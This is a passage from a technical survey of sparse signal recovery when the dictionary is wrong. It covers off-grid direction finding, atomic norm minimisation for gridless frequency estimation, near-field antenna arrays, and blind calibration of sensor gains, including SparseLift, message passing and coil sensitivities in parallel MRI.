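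Tan and colleagues compared their joint method with an alternating solver for normally distributed offsets, using random dictionaries of 100 atoms and codes that each used three of them. Their method had the smaller error at every number of measurements from 30 to 80, and took 0.26 seconds on average, compared with 15.61 seconds for the alternating solver. In a larger test, they located 26 sources with 22 unevenly spaced antennas from the covariance of 500 readings. The error was 0.00055 in the sine of the angle, or about 0.03 degrees for sources straight ahead.

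A source exactly midway between two grid angles can be described equally well as the lower angle with the largest positive offset or the upper angle with the largest negative offset. With noise, the solver often returns both. Tan and colleagues merge them by adding their strengths and averaging their positions, weighted by strength. Merging is safe only if no two real sources are within one grid step of each other.

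### Estimating the dictionary and the code in turn

What if the decoder does not know in which direction each atom is wrong? Zhu, Leus and Giannakis (2010), in *Sparsity-Cognizant Total Least-Squares for Perturbed Compressive Sampling*, estimate a general correction F to the working dictionary by minimising

‖y − (D̂ + F)x‖₂² + ‖F‖_F² + λ‖x‖₁

where ‖F‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of F. This is sparse total least squares. For a fixed code, the best correction has a simple formula:

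F = (y − D̂x)xᵀ/(1 + ‖x‖₂²)

Substituting it back shows that the method divides the squared misfit by 1 + ‖x‖₂², so it penalizes the same misfit less when the code x, and therefore Ex, is large.

Sparse total least squares does better than the ordinary lasso in the small example with y = (3, 4) and true code (0, 0, 5), where the working dictionary has (0.8, 0.6) in place of (0.6, 0.8). The lasso drops the false atom only when λ is so large that the correct coefficient has shrunk to 2.0. Sparse total least squares drops it while the coefficient is still 3.8, and its corrected atom is within one degree of the true one.

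That success depends on having only one active atom. Every column of F is a multiple of the residual, so the method can only move active atoms parallel to it. If two atoms have errors in different directions, F cannot correct both. A single signal with m entries cannot determine mn separate errors, so Zhu and colleagues also give a structured version, in which F is a combination of known matrices with a few unknown weights. This version covers grid offsets, but its statistical justification assumes normally distributed errors, and Yang and colleagues point out that offsets confined to half a grid step are not normal.

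Zhu and colleagues offer two solvers. One gets as close as desired to the global minimum by repeatedly dividing the space of codes and discarding regions, but it isn't guaranteed to finish in polynomial time. The faster solver alternates between solving a lasso problem with F fixed and updating F with the code fixed. The objective never increases, and the process converges to a stationary point, where changing the code alone or F alone brings no improvement. Yang and colleagues also solve their modified basis pursuit by alternating, and they prove a similar result.

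Such a point can be wrong. In the small example, if the third atom can move along its derivative (−0.6, 0.8) with |β| ≤ 0.3, the best joint answer is β = 0.29 with the code (0, 0, 4.8). Alternation starts from β = 0, where exact-fit basis pursuit returns (0, 1.75, 3.75). This code leaves no residual, so no change in β can improve the fit, and alternation stops immediately with a false atom in the code. The same happens whenever the working dictionary can fit every signal exactly and the tolerance is zero.

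Allowing some misfit restarts the process, but progress is slow. With the lasso at λ = 0.1, the residual shifts the atom in the right direction, and the false atom disappears after about 20 rounds, compared with about 200 at λ = 0.01.

Alternation can also miss a source. Correcting an atom does not change the fit while its coefficient is zero, so the atom stays uncorrected. It can enter the code only if the inner product of this uncorrected atom with the residual is larger than λ. If only the corrected atom would exceed λ, alternation can stop without including it.

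Nichols and colleagues also alternate, but they recompute each sinusoid at its new frequency instead of using the derivative, so their model has no second-order error. After each lasso step, they adjust the frequencies of the large coefficients one at a time. They show that, for long recordings and well-separated tones, the misfit is approximately a convex function of the frequency within about a third of a DFT bin of the true value. On the ordinary DFT grid, a tone can be half a bin from its atom, so the grid must be at least 1.5 times as fine to ensure that each search starts in the convex region. In their tests, however, the ordinary grid did about as well as a finer one.

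In one trial with three tones and the set-up described earlier, their method found the correct frequencies and amplitudes but described one tone with two atoms that had moved to almost the same frequency. More rounds may not remove such a pair, because once two atoms coincide, any split of the amplitude between them that keeps both coefficients the same sign gives the same fit and the same sum of absolute coefficients. In a separate comparison averaged over 50 runs, a fully continuous method was slightly more accurate than alternation but much slower, taking about two minutes per problem.

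Methods based on sparse Bayesian learning, a statistical approach that estimates a separate variance for each coefficient, also moved from linear correction to a moving grid. Yang, Xie and Zhang (2011), in *Off-grid Direction of Arrival Estimation Using Sparse Bayesian Inference*, kept the derivative model and reported high accuracy even on a very coarse grid. *Root Sparse Bayesian Learning for Off-Grid DOA Estimation* (2016) instead adjusts the grid directions themselves in each round. Moving the grid greatly reduces the second-order error. If one round removes nine tenths of an offset, taking the derivative at the new position makes this error about 100 times smaller.

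## Recovering frequencies without a grid

Moving a grid point towards a source reduces basis mismatch, but a dictionary that contains the sinusoid of every frequency eliminates it, because each tone is then a single atom. The coherence and isometry guarantees fail for this infinite dictionary, as they do for very fine grids. Basis pursuit can still be extended to it, and a computer can solve the resulting problem without listing any frequencies. The main condition for recovery is that the tones are far enough apart in frequency.

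### The atomic norm

Let a(f) be the unit-length sinusoid with N samples and frequency f in bins, where f can now be any number between 0 and N. The atomic norm of a signal y is the smallest total amplitude from which sinusoids can build it:

‖y‖_A = min Σ|c_k|, over all frequencies f_k and complex amplitudes c_k with Σ c_k·a(f_k) = y

If the f_k had to come from a finite list, this would be the sum that basis pursuit minimises. *Atomic Hybrid Sparse/Diffuse Channel Estimation and Cramér-Rao Bounds Analysis* (2026) therefore describes atomic norm minimisation as an implicit extension of ℓ₁ minimisation to dictionaries without a grid.

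For a unit tone at 9.5 bins with 64 samples, the sum of absolute coefficients is about 3.6 in the DFT dictionary and 1 in the continuous dictionary. No code can have a sum below 1, because unit-length atoms with a total amplitude below 1 cannot add up to a vector of length 1.

### A search over matrices instead of frequencies

The matrix a(f)a(f)*, where * is the conjugate transpose, has the entry e^(2πif(j−l)/N)/N in row j and column l. This entry depends only on j − l, so the matrix is Toeplitz, meaning constant along each diagonal. It is also positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. Sums of such matrices with positive weights have both properties. Conversely, every positive semidefinite Toeplitz matrix is such a sum, with as many frequencies as its rank, by a classical theorem of Carathéodory and Toeplitz. An unknown Toeplitz matrix, which has only N free entries,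 can therefore replace an unknown list of frequencies.

Tang, Bhaskar and colleagues (2012), in *Compressed Sensing Off the Grid*, use this to compute the atomic norm with a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix that must be positive semidefinite. With unit-length atoms, the program is

‖y‖_A = min ½(tr T + t), over Toeplitz matrices T and numbers t for which the matrix with rows [T, y] and [y*, t] is positive semidefinite

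Any code for y gives an allowed choice, T = Σ|c_k|·a(f_k)a(f_k)* and t = Σ|c_k|, for which the objective ½(tr T + t) equals Σ|c_k|, so the minimum is at most the atomic norm. The objective also cannot fall below the atomic norm, because the semidefinite condition makes y a combination of the sinusoids in T with a total amplitude of at most √(t·tr T), which never exceeds ½(tr T + t). For the tone at 9.5, the solution is T = a(9.5)a(9.5)* and t = 1.

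If some samples are missing, the program treats them as further unknowns and finds the complete recording with the smallest atomic norm among all those that agree with the observed samples.

### The dual polynomial

The solver also returns a vector q with one weight for each observed sample. This vector defines a function of frequency, Q(f) = ⟨q, a(f)⟩, called the dual polynomial. Among all vectors for which |Q(f)| ≤ 1 at every frequency, q makes the real part of ⟨q, y⟩ as large as possible. For any code that produces y,

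Re⟨q, y⟩ = Re Σ c_k·Q(f_k) ≤ Σ|c_k|

The two sides are equal only if, at every frequency in the code, |Q| is 1 and the phase of Q cancels the phase of c_k. They are equal at the optimum, so the recovered frequencies are among the points where |Q| reaches 1. An analyst can find those points by evaluating Q with a fast Fourier transform, and then fit the amplitudes by least squares. If |Q| is below 1 at every frequency outside the code, every other code has a larger sum, and Q is a certificate that the code is right.

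With all 64 samples of the tone at 9.5, q is the tone and |Q| is the leakage curve, which falls from 1 at 9.5 to 0.64 half a bin away. Without noise, two adjacent samples are enough to find the frequency. They give |Q(f)| = |cos(π(f − 9.5)/64)|, which reaches 1 only at 9.5. But this peak is so broad that |Q| is still 0.9997 half a bin away, so a little noise would move the estimate a long way.

Two tones need more care. For tones at 9.5 and 13.5, the sum of two leakage curves has the right value at both frequencies, but each curve has a slope where the other peaks. The sum therefore rises to about 1.01 at a point 0.08 bins from each tone, so it isn't a valid certificate. Candès and Fernandez-Granda (2012), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Super-Resolution*, found a construction that avoids this. They replace the leakage curve with a function G that falls off as the fourth power of distance,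 and add multiples of its derivative:

Q(f) = Σ α_k·G(f − f_k) + β_k·G′(f − f_k)

For K tones, Q has 2K coefficients, enough to give it the required value and zero slope at every tone. If the tones are far enough apart, each α_k is within 1% of the required value, because the other tones contribute little. The rest of the proof shows that |Q| stays below 1 everywhere else.

For tones, their theorem requires at least 257 consecutive samples and a frequency spacing of at least 2/f_c, or about four bins, where f_c = (N − 1)/2. Minimising the atomic norm then recovers the frequencies and amplitudes exactly, however strong or weak the individual tones are.

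With 1,000 samples, the theorem covers up to 250 tones, while a refined version of the coherence condition covers at most three on a grid of 20,000 frequencies. *Super-Resolution of Point Sources via Convex Programming* (2015) later reduced the required spacing to 1.26/f_c, about 2.5 bins, and reported that numerical failures begin at around 1/f_c, or two bins.

### Tones that are too close

If two tones have opposite signs in the middle of the recording, Q must go from +1 to −1 between their frequencies. Q is a sum of N sinusoids in f, and even the fastest of these takes about one bin to change that much. If the tones are closer than that, no certificate exists.

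The two moved modes in the earlier four-mode example are at 9.25 and 9.75. If they have unit amplitudes and opposite signs, the absolute amplitudes in the true code sum to 2, but another code fits the same 64 samples with a sum of only 1.40. Its two largest tones are at 8.99 and 10.01, with amplitudes of about 0.6. Atomic norm minimisation returns this wrong code even from complete, noiseless data. This code is close to the one the DFT grid gives for the same pair. Linear prediction recovers both frequencies exactly.

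Without noise, the separation condition comes from the method, not the data. In the first version of their paper, Tang and colleagues show that minimising the rank of T instead of its trace would recover tones at any spacing from slightly more than 2K consecutive samples. Rank minimisation is intractable in general, and the trace is its convex substitute. They also note that if all the tones are in phase at the first sample, trace minimisation needs only the first 2K samples and no separation.

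With noise, the data limit what any method can recover. Two unit tones of opposite sign a tenth of a bin apart form a signal of length only 0.18, so noise of that length can hide them. Larger clusters are much harder to recover. Candès and Fernandez-Granda consider codes on 48 adjacent frequencies of a grid four times as fine as the DFT grid, a band 12 bins wide. For any code in a certain 24-dimensional subspace, the data retain at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ of the code's length. They conclude that no method could recover such codes, even at a signal-to-noise ratio above 145 dB.

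### Recovery from a few random samples

Candès and Fernandez-Granda assume consecutive samples. Tang and colleagues extended the result to compressed sensing, where the decoder has only M of the N samples, chosen uniformly at random. Their theorem makes two assumptions about the K tones:

- Any two frequencies are at least 1/⌊(N − 1)/4⌋ cycles per sample apart, or about four bins. For N = 64 the exact figure is 4.3.
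- The phases of the coefficients are independent and uniformly distributed.

There is then a constant C such that, if

M ≥ C·max{log²(N/p), K·log(K/p)·log(N/p)}

the semidefinite program recovers the missing samples and all the frequencies exactly, with probability at least 1 − p. The number of samples is thus of order K log K log N, so it grows with the number of tones and only slowly with the length of the recording. The theorem does not give a value for C.

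A certificate for this problem can use only the observed samples, so most of the coefficients of Q must be zero. Tang and colleagues start from the polynomial for complete data, keep a random subset of its terms, and show that the result stays close to the original if M is large enough. They need random phases for this step but believe the requirement is merely technical.

Spreading the samples out improves the resolution. With 64 consecutive samples, the guarantee requires the tones' frequencies to be about 4/64 cycles per sample apart. With 64 samples chosen at random from 1,024, the required spacing falls to 4/1,024, provided that 64 samples are enough for the number of tones present.

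In simulations with N = 128, recovery sometimes failed when two tones were just over one bin apart. With a minimum spacing of 1.5 bins, it succeeded almost up to K = M/2, where there are as many unknowns as measurements. In the work on consecutive samples, failures began at a wider spacing of two bins, probably because that work allows any combination of signs, including the worst, which random phases rarely produce.

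The same paper compares the semidefinite program with basis pursuit on grids 4, 16 and 64 times as fine as the DFT grid, in 1,920 noiseless trials with N between 64 and 256:

| Method | Median error | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic norm, no grid | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 34 s |
| Basis pursuit, grid 4 times as fine | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 12 s |
| Basis pursuit, grid 16 times as fine | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 s |
| Basis pursuit, grid 64 times as fine | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 70 s |

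The gridless method was much more accurate, and faster than the finest grid. But with even 1% measurement noise, the difference between errors of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ would hardly matter. Both methods ran on the same general-purpose solver, so the times may not reflect how fast either would be with specialised software.

### What survives noise

Exact recovery is impossible with noise, because the smallest disturbance can shift a frequency by a small amount. The first guarantee of Candès and Fernandez-Granda for noisy data returns to a grid, F times as fine as the ordinary one. If tones on this grid are at least five bins apart and F is more than about 3, then

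‖x̂ − x‖₁ ≤ 45·F²·η

where η is the noise level, also measured as a sum of absolute values. For F = 4, the error could be 720 times the noise.

The factor F² comes from the shape of the dual polynomial. Close to a tone, |Q| falls below 1 only as the square of the distance, so at the next grid point it can be as high as 1 − 0.088/F², or 0.994 for F = 4. Moving some amplitude to that neighbour therefore hardly changes the sum of absolute coefficients, and a little noise is enough for the move to lower the objective.

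*Super-Resolution from Noisy Data* (2012) extends the result to continuous positions. The error between the estimate and the truth, measured at a chosen finer resolution, again grows in proportion to the noise and to the square of the refinement. *Support detection in super-resolution* (Fernandez-Granda, 2013) shows that the convex program can also locate the sources from noisy data under the same kind of separation condition.

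Tang and colleagues left the theory for noisy random samples to later work. They give one example, with three tones, 18 of 40 samples observed, and noise whose norm is about a third of the observed signal's. In that example, the program recovered the frequencies approximately.

A separate difficulty is that |Q| may equal 1 everywhere and then gives no information about the frequencies. *Super-resolution by means of Beurling minimal extrapolation* (2016) discusses this failure, and Tang and colleagues describe a case in which all the coefficients are positive and every sample is available. They prove that standard interior-point solvers find a proper certificate whenever one exists.

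### When the waves are not flat

Removing the grid eliminates only the part of the dictionary error E that the grid causes. If the formula for a(f) is wrong, some error remains for every choice of frequencies.

Large antenna arrays are a current example. The sinusoidal atoms used in direction finding model flat waves, like those arriving from a distant source. Waves from a nearby source are noticeably curved, so the array's response depends on the source's distance as well as its direction. *Near-Field Channel Estimation and Joint Angle-Range Recovery in XL-MIMO Systems* (Xi and Yang, 2025) gives the usual boundary between near and far sources as the Rayleigh distance, 2L²/λ, where L is the length of the array and λ is the wavelength.

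An array of 64 antennas spaced half a wavelength apart at 100 GHz is 9.4 cm long, and its near-field boundary is at 6 metres. For a source straight ahead at that distance, the best single sinusoid leaves a residual with about 12% of the norm of the array's response. At 1 metre, the residual is 63%. A gridless program with flat-wave atoms would need extra sinusoids to fit this residual.

Xi and Yang approximate the curvature to second order, which turns each path into a sinusoid multiplied by an unknown waveform called a chirp. They show that all the chirps lie close to a known subspace whose dimension grows only as √N for N antennas. An atomic norm for these products gives the angles without a grid, along with rough distances. They then refine both by fitting the exact spherical-wave formula with nonlinear least squares, which removes error left by the approximation. *A Convex Demixing Approach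 for Hybrid-Field Channel Estimation of XL-MIMO Systems* (2025) separates distant sources from nearby ones when both are present, using a different atomic norm for each.

Daei, Fodor and Skoglund (2026), in *Convexity Meets Curvature*, object that the physics does not determine the subspace, so someone has to tune its dimension. They expand the curved wave into harmonics of the angle, which keeps the angle continuous, but they put the distances on a grid of ten values between 0.1 and 6 metres. In their simulation with 64 antennas and three paths, the estimates matched the truth, but the true distances were on the grid, so the simulation did not test distance mismatch.

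*Living Off the Grid* (2026), a second paper by the same authors, removes this grid as well by using inverse distance as the second continuous variable. From 20 noiseless measurements, the program recovered the angles and distances of two paths.

Both papers replace the grid error with an approximation error, which the first paper bounds. One part of the bound comes from the neglected curvature and the other from the omitted harmonics. By the paper's criterion, the first part is small for this array only beyond about 1.3 metres, but the simulated distances start at 0.1 metres. The second part is guaranteed to be small with about 270 angular harmonics on each side of zero, but both simulations used 20. The first experiment used the truncated model for recovery, so its success supports the convex program more than the approximation of the physics.

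The extra variable also makes the program larger. With 64 antennas, the matrix in the second paper has 226 rows, compared with 65 for flat waves. The computation per iteration grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of rows, and according to the paper, larger arrays would need a different kind of solver.

The simple formula also fails for wideband signals, because the response to a given direction changes across the band. Chen and Xu (2026), in *Sufficient Conditions for Unique Optimizer of Two-Dimensional Atomic Norm Minimization*, construct a certificate for this case with an array at each end of the link. The certificate requires a spacing of nearly five of the smaller array's bins at every frequency in the band, and at least 1,025 antennas in the larger array.

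### Uneven measurements in radar tomography

The Toeplitz matrix relies on equally spaced samples, or on a random subset of them. In radar tomography from space, each satellite pass provides one sample, and the orbits are not evenly spaced. *Geometry-Decoupled Deep Unfolding for Gridless Super-Resolution TomoSAR Under Nonuniform Baselines* works around this by multiplying pairs of measurements. Each product depends mainly on the distance between the two orbits, so the method can relate all the products to one evenly spaced sequence. A 12-layer neural network then cleans up the sequence and pushes it towards a positive semidefinite Toeplitz matrix. A standard method recovers the heights from that matrix.

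In simulations with one reflecting object and a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 dB, the new method had a root-mean-square height error of 0.70 metres, compared with 0.98 metres for an earlier gridless method and 1.18 metres for two methods with a grid spacing of 1 metre. Rounding to the nearest metre adds an error of only 0.29 metres, so the grid explains little of their larger error. When two objects were one Rayleigh resolution (36 metres) apart, the new method separated and located both in about 90% of trials. The grid methods did about as well, but the earlier gridless method succeeded in only 54%.

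The network was trained on 20 passes but also worked with 8 to 28, because only a known matrix describing the orbits has to change. For two objects 0.6 of a Rayleigh resolution apart, at 10 dB, the success rate rose from 32% with 8 passes to 76% with 28. In exchange for this flexibility, the paired products introduce new approximation errors, and the method lacks the certificate that a convex program provides.

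### Atoms without a formula

Gridless recovery is also possible for some other families of atoms. *Unlocking Off-the-Grid Sparse Recovery with Unlimited Sensing* (Guo and Bhandari, 2025) recovers the arrival times of light pulses, where the atoms are shifted copies of one smooth pulse. It uses a non-convex method instead of an atomic norm. In hardware tests with surfaces 0.7 to 1.6 metres apart, the error in the estimated separation was as low as 2 cm. The method still requires a known pulse shape.

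Without a formula for the atoms, one could measure them at many parameter values and interpolate between them. Using the atomic norm would then require a way to check that |⟨q, a⟩| ≤ 1 for every atom in the interpolated family, as the semidefinite program does for sinusoids. It would also require a separation condition under which a certificate exists, and a bound on the interpolation error. Tang and colleagues list the extension to other continuous families as an open problem.

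A learned dictionary usually has no parameter, such as frequency, that defines atoms between those in its finite list of estimated directions. Allowing every direction would make the problem trivial, because the atomic norm would be the Euclidean norm and every signal would have a one-atom code. One compromise lets each atom move by at most a distance ρ from its estimate. For nonnegative codes, minimising the atomic norm is then equivalent to basis pursuit with a tolerance of ρ times the sum of the coefficients. This tolerance grows with the coefficients, as the disturbance Ex does, but the method does not determine the direction of each atom's error.

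## Sensors with unknown gains

A badly calibrated sensor affects every atom in the dictionary, in the same way for every signal. If a microphone's gain is 10% too high, every entry in its row of the dictionary is 10% too large. By contrast, a frequency or angle that falls between grid points affects one atom, and the offsets differ from signal to signal.

Let A be the nominal dictionary, which the decoder knows, and let g_i be the unknown gain of sensor i. The model is

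y = diag(g)Ax + e

so the true dictionary is diag(g)A and the working dictionary is A. If the decoder knew the gains, it could divide each measurement by its gain and return to the ordinary problem. If it ignores them, the relative perturbation is at most the largest value of |1/g_i − 1|. Gains within 10% of 1 therefore give a perturbation of at most 11%.

In the three-atom example, suppose the second sensor has a gain of 0.75. The code (0, 0, 5) then produces (3, 3) instead of (3, 4). Exact-fit basis pursuit with the nominal atoms returns (0.75, 0, 3.75), which wrongly includes the first atom and has an error of 29% of the true code's Euclidean norm.

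### What the data can determine

Doubling every gain and halving every coefficient leaves the data unchanged, so calibration can recover the gains and the code only up to a scale factor. This ambiguity is harmless in most applications because it doesn't affect the support or the ratios between coefficients.

The ambiguity is worse with a single signal and completely free gains. Any atom without a zero entry then fits the data exactly, because each gain can equal that sensor's measurement divided by the atom's corresponding entry. Sparsity cannot help choose among these atoms, because each fit uses only one.

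Counting unknowns shows what could help. Let the signals be K-sparse with known supports, and subtract one unknown for the common factor. With 50 measurements per signal and ten active atoms, the counts are:

| Situation | Unknowns | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| One signal, free gains | 50 + 10 − 1 = 59 | 50 |
| Two signals, same free gains | 50 + 20 − 1 = 69 | 100 |
| 21 signals, same free gains | 50 + 210 − 1 = 259 | 1,050 |
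| One signal, gains set by five parameters | 5 + 10 − 1 = 14 | 50 |

Calibration is possible when many signals share the same gains, or when a few parameters determine all the gains. Otherwise, there are more unknowns than measurements.

Enough measurements are necessary, but the signals must also be diverse. If every signal uses the same single atom, a different atom with different gains fits all of them equally well. Some dictionaries have further ambiguities that more signals cannot resolve. In direction finding with a line of antennas, for example, gains whose phases increase at a constant rate along the line turn the atom for each direction u into the atom for u + b, so they cannot be distinguished from a shift of all the sources by b.

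### Many signals and free gains

In *Blind calibration for compressed sensing by convex optimization*, Gribonval, Chardon and Daudet (2011) calibrate the sensors from several unknown sparse signals. They call this blind because it needs no known test signal. The columns of a matrix Y are the L measured signals, and the columns of X are their codes. The natural approach is to minimise ‖X‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients, subject to Y = diag(g)AX. This problem is not convex, because the unknown gains g multiply the unknown codes X.

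If no gain is zero, however, one can solve for the inverse gains δ_i = 1/g_i instead. The constraint becomes

diag(δ)Y = AX

which is linear in δ and X together. On its own it allows the useless solution in which both are zero, so Gribonval and colleagues also fix the sum of the inverse gains. The complete program is

minimise ‖X‖₁ subject to diag(δ)Y = AX and δ₁ + … + δ_m = m

This problem is convex, so standard software can solve it without getting stuck at a poor local solution, as the alternating methods used for grid offsets can. The global solution can still be wrong if there are too few signals. With one signal, the two constraints reduce to a single linear equation in the code. The sparsest solution to that equation uses one atom, so the program returns a one-atom code whatever the true code was.

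When the gains are positive, fixing the sum of the δ_i only removes the scale ambiguity, but if they have arbitrary phases, the true inverse gains may nearly cancel in the sum. Meeting the condition then requires scaling up the true solution, which makes its ‖X‖₁ large, so a wrong solution can have a smaller norm. Gribonval and colleagues mention the alternative of fixing one inverse gain, δ₁ = 1, which avoids the cancellation.

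Their experiment used Gaussian dictionaries with 100 atoms and positive gains whose logarithms were normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They repeated each setting 50 times and counted a recovery as successful if the correlation between true and estimated codes exceeded 99.5%. Ordinary basis pursuit, which ignores the gains, behaved as follows:

| σ | Typical gain error | Result without calibration |
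|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 dB (1%) | Almost as good as with correct gains |
| 0.032 | 0.3 dB (3%) | Almost as good as with correct gains |
| 0.1 | 0.9 dB (10%) | Succeeds for far fewer combinations of sparsity and measurements |
| 0.32 and above | 2.7 dB or more | No successful region left |

With blind calibration and 21 signals, recovery still succeeded at σ = 1, an error of 8.7 dB. Typical gains at that level range from about 0.4 to 2.7.

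Gribonval and colleagues describe the failure without calibration as spectacular, but it probably looks sudden partly because of how they define success. Their threshold, a correlation of 99.5%, corresponds to a code error of 10% after rescaling. In Herman and Strohmer's simulations, perturbing a Gaussian matrix by 10% also produced a code error of about 10%. The error may therefore grow gradually and cross the threshold at around σ = 0.1.

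The improvement from calibration is much too large to explain in this way. In tests with fixed sparsity and a fixed number of measurements, calibration raised the tolerable σ about tenfold, as long as the number of signals exceeded a threshold. This threshold did not clearly depend on the number of atoms. But when the gain errors were very small and there were too few signals, calibration made the results worse, because treating the gains as unknowns added more uncertainty than it removed.

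The paper has no recovery theorem, and its experiments have no additive noise. *Self-Calibration and Bilinear Inverse Problems via Linear Least Squares* (2016) also solves for inverse gains, but uses least squares instead of the ℓ₁ objective. Least squares takes less computation and does not require sparse signals. Without sparsity, though, each new signal adds n unknown coefficients and only m measurements, so with one fixed dictionary there are enough equations to determine the unknowns only if there are more measurements per signal than atoms.

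### One signal and few gain parameters

Gains often vary smoothly from one sensor to the next, for example when temperature or humidity changes across an array. Ling and Strohmer (2015), in *Self-Calibration and Biconvex Compressive Sensing*, use this smoothness to calibrate from a single signal. They assume that g = Bh, where B is a known matrix whose p columns are gain patterns and h contains the p unknown coefficients. For example, the columns of B can be the first p columns of the DFT matrix, which describe gains that change slowly along the array.

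Let b_i and a_i be the ith rows of B and A, written as column vectors. Without noise, measurement i is

y_i = (b_iᵀh)(a_iᵀx) = b_iᵀ(hxᵀ)a_i

The products of unknowns now appear only in the matrix Z = hxᵀ, and y_i is linear in Z. Replacing two unknown vectors with the matrix of their products is called lifting. It also removes the scale ambiguity, because doubling h and halving x does not change Z.

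In the three-atom example, the gains (1, 0.75) are 0.875 times the pattern (1, 1) plus 0.125 times the pattern (1, −1). With x = (0, 0, 5), the rows of Z are (0, 0, 4.375) and (0, 0, 0.625). The unused atoms give columns of zeros. In general Z has pn entries, of which at most pK are nonzero, so Ling and Strohmer solve

minimise ‖Z‖₁ subject to b_iᵀZa_i = y_i for every i

This method, SparseLift, is ordinary basis pursuit with a larger dictionary. Each of the dictionary's pn atoms is the entry-by-entry product of a gain pattern and an original atom.

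If A is Gaussian and the columns of B are orthonormal, SparseLift recovers Z exactly with high probability when

m/log² m ≥ C·μ²·pK·log(pn)

μ is √m times the largest absolute entry of B, and C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. For DFT patterns, μ is 1, its smallest possible value. A similar result holds when A consists of random rows of the DFT matrix. So SparseLift needs about pK measurements, up to logarithmic factors. If every sensor has its own free gain, then B is the identity, p = m and μ² = m, so the condition cannot hold, which agrees with the counting argument.

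With additive noise of length at most η, the error in Z is at most a constant times √(pK)·η, with another logarithmic factor for the DFT version. This bound does not depend on how far the gains are from 1, and it is zero when there is no noise. Basis pursuit with an uncorrected dictionary has neither property. After estimating Z, Ling and Strohmer take its best rank-one approximation and split that into the gain parameters and the code.

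Their simulations used 128 measurements and 256 atoms, with the number of gain parameters and the number of active atoms each ranging from 1 to 15. Recovery was satisfactory when pK, the number of nonzero entries in Z, was below about 70, which means at least roughly 1.8 measurements per nonzero entry. In another test, the number of measurements needed for exact recovery was nearly proportional to pK.

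That number is much larger than the p + K suggested by counting. With eight gain parameters and eight active atoms, for example, the product is 64 and the sum is 16. SparseLift treats the entries of Z as independent, although all its rows are multiples of one another. Ling and Strohmer tried adding the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, to favour matrices of rank one. The best weight gave results similar to SparseLift's, and a larger weight was usually worse. They cite an earlier theorem that combining the two norms cannot require far fewer measurements than using the better one alone. Finding an efficient method with a guarantee near p + K remained an open problem.

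SparseLift also produced estimates close to the true directions in a simulated direction-finding problem that the theorem doesn't cover. The array had 64 antennas in a circle, and four parameters determined their gains. Three sources sent identical signals from −10, 5 and 20 degrees, and the array took one reading at a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 dB. All three sources were exactly on the one-degree grid, so the test had gain errors but no basis mismatch.

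The same mathematics applies to a radio channel with echoes. The echoes convolve the transmitted signal with an unknown response, which multiplies each of the signal's Fourier coefficients by an unknown gain. If the echoes are short, a few parameters determine all the gains. In a simulation with five channel parameters, five active coefficients and 128 measurements, SparseLift's error fell steadily as the noise decreased.

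### Getting closer to the sum

*Parametric Bilinear Generalized Approximate Message Passing* (Parker and Schniter, 2015) estimates the gain parameters and coefficients without lifting. It treats both as random variables with simple priors, such as one in which most coefficients are exactly zero, and keeps an estimate and a variance for every unknown. In each round, it updates the coefficients using the current gains and the gains using the current coefficients, giving less weight to quantities that are still uncertain. It can also learn the settings of the priors, such as the fraction of active atoms, from the data.

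On the SparseLift test with 128 measurements and 256 atoms, the new method succeeded for a much larger range of gain parameters and active atoms, even though Parker and Schniter required an error below 0.1% instead of 1%. The shape of the successful region suggests that the number of measurements needed is proportional to p + K, not pK. The constant is well above 1, and Parker and Schniter say the region was "not close to the counting bound". In another test, with purely random products in place of gains, the method came very close to that bound, so the gain structure seems to make the problem harder for message passing.

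They also compared message passing with a weighted version of the structured total least squares method of Zhu and colleagues. The dictionary was a known matrix plus ten known matrices with unknown weights, and the code had ten active atoms out of 256. With about 51 or more measurements, message passing was nearly as accurate as an oracle that knew the weights and the support. Total least squares needed about 77 measurements, and its squared error was about ten times larger.

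However, the method has no recovery guarantee, and its derivation assumes large matrices with independent Gaussian entries. *Bilinear Recovery using Adaptive Vector-AMP* (Sarkar, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version that allows a wider class of matrices. When the matrix entries had a nonzero average, the earlier method lost much more accuracy than the new one. On the self-calibration test, the two did about equally well, and both clearly outperformed SparseLift. The newer method can still get stuck at a wrong solution, in which case Sarkar and colleagues suggest restarting it from its last estimate of the dictionary parameters.

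Avoiding lifting also saves computation, because lifting turns p + n unknowns into pn. Sarkar and colleagues tested a message-passing method that uses lifting, but only with fewer than ten gain parameters, because larger cases took too much computation.

### Coil sensitivities in parallel MRI

An MRI scanner can shorten a scan by using several receiver coils at once, each of which records only some of the image's Fourier coefficients. Every coil is more sensitive to some parts of the body than to others, and measuring these sensitivities separately is difficult and costly. *Auto-Calibration and Biconvex Compressive Sensing with Applications to Parallel MRI* (Ni and Strohmer, 2024) estimates the sensitivities together with the image.

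Here the unknown gains multiply the pixels of the image before the Fourier measurement, whereas in the earlier methods they multiply the measurements. Solving for inverse gains no longer makes the problem linear, because a coil that records only part of the Fourier transform does not determine the weighted image. The ambiguity is also much larger, because one can multiply every coil's sensitivity at a pixel by any nonzero number and divide the image at that pixel by the same number without changing the measurements, and this number can differ for each pixel.

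Assuming only that the image is sparse leaves too many unknowns. With C coils, N pixels and m Fourier samples per coil, there are Cm measurements, while the sensitivities alone have CN unknown values, which is at least as many. Ni and Strohmer therefore assume that each sensitivity is a combination of p smooth patterns, such as low-order polynomials, and that the image has only K nonzero coefficients in a wavelet or similar basis. This leaves pC + K unknowns. Because all the coils record the same image, each additional coil adds p unknowns and m measurements.

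Ni and Strohmer lift the problem and minimise a mixed norm that uses the sparsity pattern shared by the coils. Their guarantee allows for noise and approximately sparse images, and they support it with experiments on simulated and real MRI data. It requires more than pC + K measurements, but they knew of no convex method that could succeed with only that many.

### Antennas with unknown gains and positions

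If an antenna is out of place, the phase error in its reading depends on the direction of the source, so one gain per antenna cannot describe it. Ling and Strohmer left displaced sensors for later work. *Sensor Calibration for Off-the-Grid Spectral Estimation* (2017) combined unknown gains with continuous frequencies. It uses several readings and requires only that there be more sensors than frequencies. Chatelier, Mateos-Ramos and colleagues (2026) add unknown positions in *Model-based learning for DoA estimation and array calibration via continuous sparse recovery*. An array with displaced antennas lacks the regular structure that makes atomic norm minimisation practical, so they use greedy pursuit followed by gradient descent.

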